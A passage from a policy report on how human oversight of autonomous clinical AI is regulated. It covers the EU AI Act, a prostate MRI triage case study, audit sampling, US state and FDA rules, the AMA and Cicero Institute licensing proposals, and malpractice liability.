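National authorities will enforce the duties and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large organization. Each country decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, which include many European hospitals. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff attended training. Checking whether anyone uses the button takes more work but should be possible from the logs.

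### Prostate scans that no radiologist reads

Shojaei and colleagues examine what the Act would mean for an AI that sorts prostate MRI scans. Their legal case study uses no patient data, so it can show how the controls should fit together but not how well they work.

The AI analyzes each scan and the patient's clinical information, then sorts the scan into one of three groups. If its confidence that there is no significant cancer is high enough, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. If it finds no cancer but its confidence is too low, or if it finds possible cancer, the scan goes to a radiologist. On Liu and Liu's scale, the first group is at level A3 and the other two are close to A1.

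This design includes all three human checks. An uncertain result from the AI serves as the alert. Staff can override the AI by sending any scan to a radiologist, for example because the image is poor, and they record the reason. For the audit, radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the AI ruled out.

A radiologist who reads a suspicious scan can easily disagree with the AI, but nobody reads the scans that the AI has confidently ruled out, which is where patients most need the override. Someone else has to notice a problem with those scans, such as the technician who took the images or a urologist who learns something new about the patient. The system can therefore meet Article 14's requirement for an override even if hardly anyone is in a position to use it on these scans.

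A random sample of the scans an AI rules out may be too small to show that it rarely misses cancer. Shojaei and colleagues cite research in which letting AI rule out scans cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%. If that means 125 of every 1,000 scans go unread, a 10% sample would contain 12 or 13 of them. Even if radiologists found no cancers in that sample, the AI could still be missing cancer in up to about 21% of the scans it rules out. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need to read about 300 ruled-out scans without finding a miss, which is every ruled-out scan from 2,400 patients. A hospital would do better to have radiologists read all the ruled-out scans at first and move to sampling later, much as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals.

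The case study also relies on urologists and pathologists to report cancers that the AI missed. This will catch some, but a patient whose scan looks clear is less likely to have a biopsy, so a missed cancer may not be found for years. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for such cases, and a hospital that wants to learn from late diagnoses should keep its logs much longer.

The rules are stricter once staff find a missed cancer. Any missed or delayed diagnosis of significant cancer counts as an incident, and a cluster of them is a suspected serious incident that the hospital must report. The maker must notify the authorities of a death within 10 days and of other serious incidents usually within 15 days. The hospital might also have to switch off the rule-out group for one type of scanner and send those scans to radiologists until the maker fixes the fault.

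It is still unclear whether the Act requires checking each output or checking that the system as a whole works properly. If a radiologist had to check every output, the AI would save no reading time. Shojaei and colleagues prefer to escalate only uncertain cases and monitor the rest, partly because clinicians' attention fades when they use AI routinely. They call on regulators to define minimum oversight actions and thresholds for escalation. Without these, two hospitals could both claim to comply even if one read 10% of the scans the AI had ruled out and the other read none.

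### State and federal rules in the United States

Several US states regulate AI in patient care, but few of their laws deal with how a clinician checks it. One Texas law does, according to a state law summary by the American Medical Association. It allows practitioners to use AI if they stay within the scope of their license and review all records created with it, following standards set by the Texas Medical Board. A clinician who only skims the records may still appear to have met this duty, and the board would probably learn of a careless review only from a complaint or a lawsuit.

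The Texas insurance department can audit the algorithms that health plans use to decide whether care is necessary, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

Other state laws are mostly about disclosure. Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and Oregon bars chatbots from using the title "nurse", according to the law firm Cooley's overview *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). California's AB 3030 requires a notice on AI-written messages to patients about their care, but waives it if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The waiver gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians approve drafts, but it can't ensure that they read them carefully.

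The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software does not count if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyze medical images and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. An AI that reads prostate scans is therefore a device, but one that suggests a drug and shows its reasons may not be. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance and said it would not enforce device rules on some software that gives only a single recommendation.

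The exemption requires that the clinician be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, but not that the clinician actually review them. It also makes little sense for a clinical agent at A3, since the agent acts before any clinician reviews the recommendation. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published the view that Utah's AI prescription renewals meet the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is a matter for the states. The FDA had not commented publicly, and a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe with state approval was still in committee.

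The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends seven elements, including a governance structure, staff training, ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. None of the seven is specifically about overrides or alerts. The guidance is voluntary, as is the Joint Commission's certification.

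| Rule or guidance | Override | Alerts on doubtful cases | Audits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required from 2027 or 2028 | Not specifically required | Monitoring and logs required, but no set sample of cases | Outside assessors before most medical devices go on sale, then national authorities |
| Texas law on AI-created records | Clinician must review the records | Not required | Not required | State regulators, probably after a complaint |
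| FDA device rules | No general requirement | No general requirement | Makers and hospitals must report certain deaths and injuries | The FDA, for software that counts as a device |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Not specifically recommended | Not specifically recommended | Quality monitoring recommended | No one, unless the hospital seeks certification |

Only the EU Act clearly requires that a person be able to stop the AI, and none of the four requires a hospital to show how often its staff do so. The alert column has the fewest entries, although oversight of an agent that works alone depends most on alerts.

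### Earning authority or getting a license

The AMA published a framework for AI agents on October 13, 2026. Its main principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic, *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, 2026). The framework includes four questions about which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable (Vaidya, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, 2026). The AMA accepts a form of licensing only as permission for an AI "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not to practice medicine.

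This would allow more autonomy than some of the AMA's other statements suggest. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that in August the AMA insisted that humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced. The AMA has also adopted a policy that AI tools should work as part of a physician-led team. These positions are compatible if a doctor sets an agent's limits and the agent acts within them, but not if "in the loop" means a doctor approves every case. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in keeping them central, though this doesn't make its demand for evidence less reasonable.

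The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license AI companies as healthcare providers. According to Nonalgorithmic, version 2.1 of the institute's model bill, posted in September 2026, would allow fully autonomous AI to sort patients by urgency, diagnose and treat them, and write prescriptions with no human supervising each case. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* presents this as a safety-first alternative to state bans and a way to ease clinician shortages and lower costs. *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the institute's summary of an earlier version, adds that AI services without a license can't get reimbursed. Companies then have to charge patients directly, which excludes people who can't pay. A licensed company would have to carry insurance comparable to malpractice cover.

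Under version 2.1, a new company gets a two-year provisional license, then a full license once its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state doesn't decide on the provisional license within 90 days, the company gets one automatically based on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricts what an AI provider may do needs two-thirds support on an advisory board appointed by the governor.

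Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice". ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model law for state legislators, contains much the same plan. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, an article by AFT, a union that represents teachers and healthcare workers, object that the bill would weaken patient protections and the human relationships that good care depends on.

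The AMA and the Cicero Institute both want AI to meet a performance standard, but the AMA wants evidence that it does before the AI treats patients. The Cicero bill lets a company treat patients while it gathers the evidence, on the view that waiting also harms people who can't see a doctor. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify an automatic license. An understaffed state office could miss the 90-day deadline, and an AI that no regulator had examined would then start treating patients.

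Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, take the opposite position and want human override built into every autonomous diagnostic agent as a minimum standard. They write about sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, for example, software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis without a trained reader on site. Patients there have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result, and a false negative can leave someone untreated and infectious. Brown and Yamoah also want patients to be told that an AI is making the decision and given an explanation they can understand.

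Hospitals and clinics use this software because they have too few radiologists. If the rule required a radiologist to be available before each result took effect, some patients might get no screening at all. A right to a later check by a radiologist elsewhere would be cheaper and would still let patients challenge a result. But it would help only those who had a reason to doubt the result, so clinics would also need to audit a sample of negative scans.

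Bergman, a contributor to Penn LDI, suggests a middle course for the United States. Congress would create a federal office, funded by developer fees, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. This would separate the body that tests the AI from the company that sells it. Neither the AMA's principle nor the Cicero bill's sworn statement does this on its own.

### Liability for following or overriding the AI

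In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably careful clinician would have done) and that this caused harm. Using AI doesn't change that basic test. The table shows where the risk usually lies.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Little risk | The clinician may be liable if a careful colleague would have noticed the error. The hospital or maker may be liable too |
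| Clinician overrode it | The clinician may be liable if the override was careless and harmed the patient | Little risk |

A clinician who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly should not be liable. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in JAMA in 2019 that the safest course for doctors is to use AI to confirm decisions that standard care already supports. This protects patients from strange advice but discourages doctors from following unusual advice that is right. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. Ignoring AI would then be riskier for doctors.

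In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. Doctors looked more reasonable if they had accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than if they had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not make them look more reasonable in the same way. The participants judged written scenarios rather than real cases, but the results suggest that jurors may hold a doctor liable more readily for overriding an AI than for following it.

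Software design can add to the fear of being sued. Accepting a recommendation often takes one click, while overriding it may require a written reason that a patient's lawyer can later quote in court. Some emergency physicians at Duke worried about this when they decided not to treat a patient for sepsis. Doctors still override most medication alerts, so the fear doesn't stop them when they consider many of the alerts useless. It probably influences them more when the AI is usually right and the case is uncertain, which is when independent judgment would be most valuable.

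Hospitals usually share liability for the negligence of the clinicians they employ, and patients can also sue a hospital for choosing or configuring a tool badly. Claims against the tool's maker are harder to predict in the United States because courts there have not consistently treated software as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and is due to cover products sold after December 9, 2026. Patients there will have to prove that the software was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless.

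The AMA's liability brief of October 29 proposes to divide responsibility according to each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers would be responsible for what they design, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the brief as building on the AMA's recent guidance on governance. Courts don't have to follow the proposal. It also serves the AMA's members, because the association wants to limit their liability for AI errors. In comments on the White House's AI plan, the AMA said that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

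The AMA's proposal would change how courts judge approval before release. If a hospital gives a doctor 200 drafts to approve in a day and one contains a dangerous omission, a rule that the person who signs is responsible puts the blame on the doctor. Under the AMA's rule, the hospital would share the blame because it set a pace too fast for anyone to review the drafts properly. This seems fairer, and it would give hospitals a financial reason to allow enough reading time. But a speaker on an AMA panel, quoted by Medical Economics, told physicians who use AI that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and a doctor would be unwise to assume that courts will be more lenient.

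At A3, there may be no clinician to blame. A radiologist who never saw a prostate scan because the AI ruled it out can't have misread it, so the patient's claim would be against the hospital or the maker. The Cicero bill would put liability on the licensed company and shield the physician it names as medical director from automatic professional liability for what the AI does. Utah's agreement protects Doctronic's physicians from state discipline. This protection is reasonable for someone who had no chance to stop the error, but it should not cover a medical director who knew about a fault and let the AI keep running.

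A hospital that can't cite a clinician's signature has more reason to pay for good alerts and regular audits. But an audit creates a written record of the AI's mistakes, which patients' lawyers would want as evidence. US laws on peer review and patient safety keep many such records out of court, though the protection varies by state and by how the hospital organizes the review. A hospital should find out whether these laws protect its case audit board's records before the board first meets, because members who expect their notes to appear in a lawsuit are likely to write less down.
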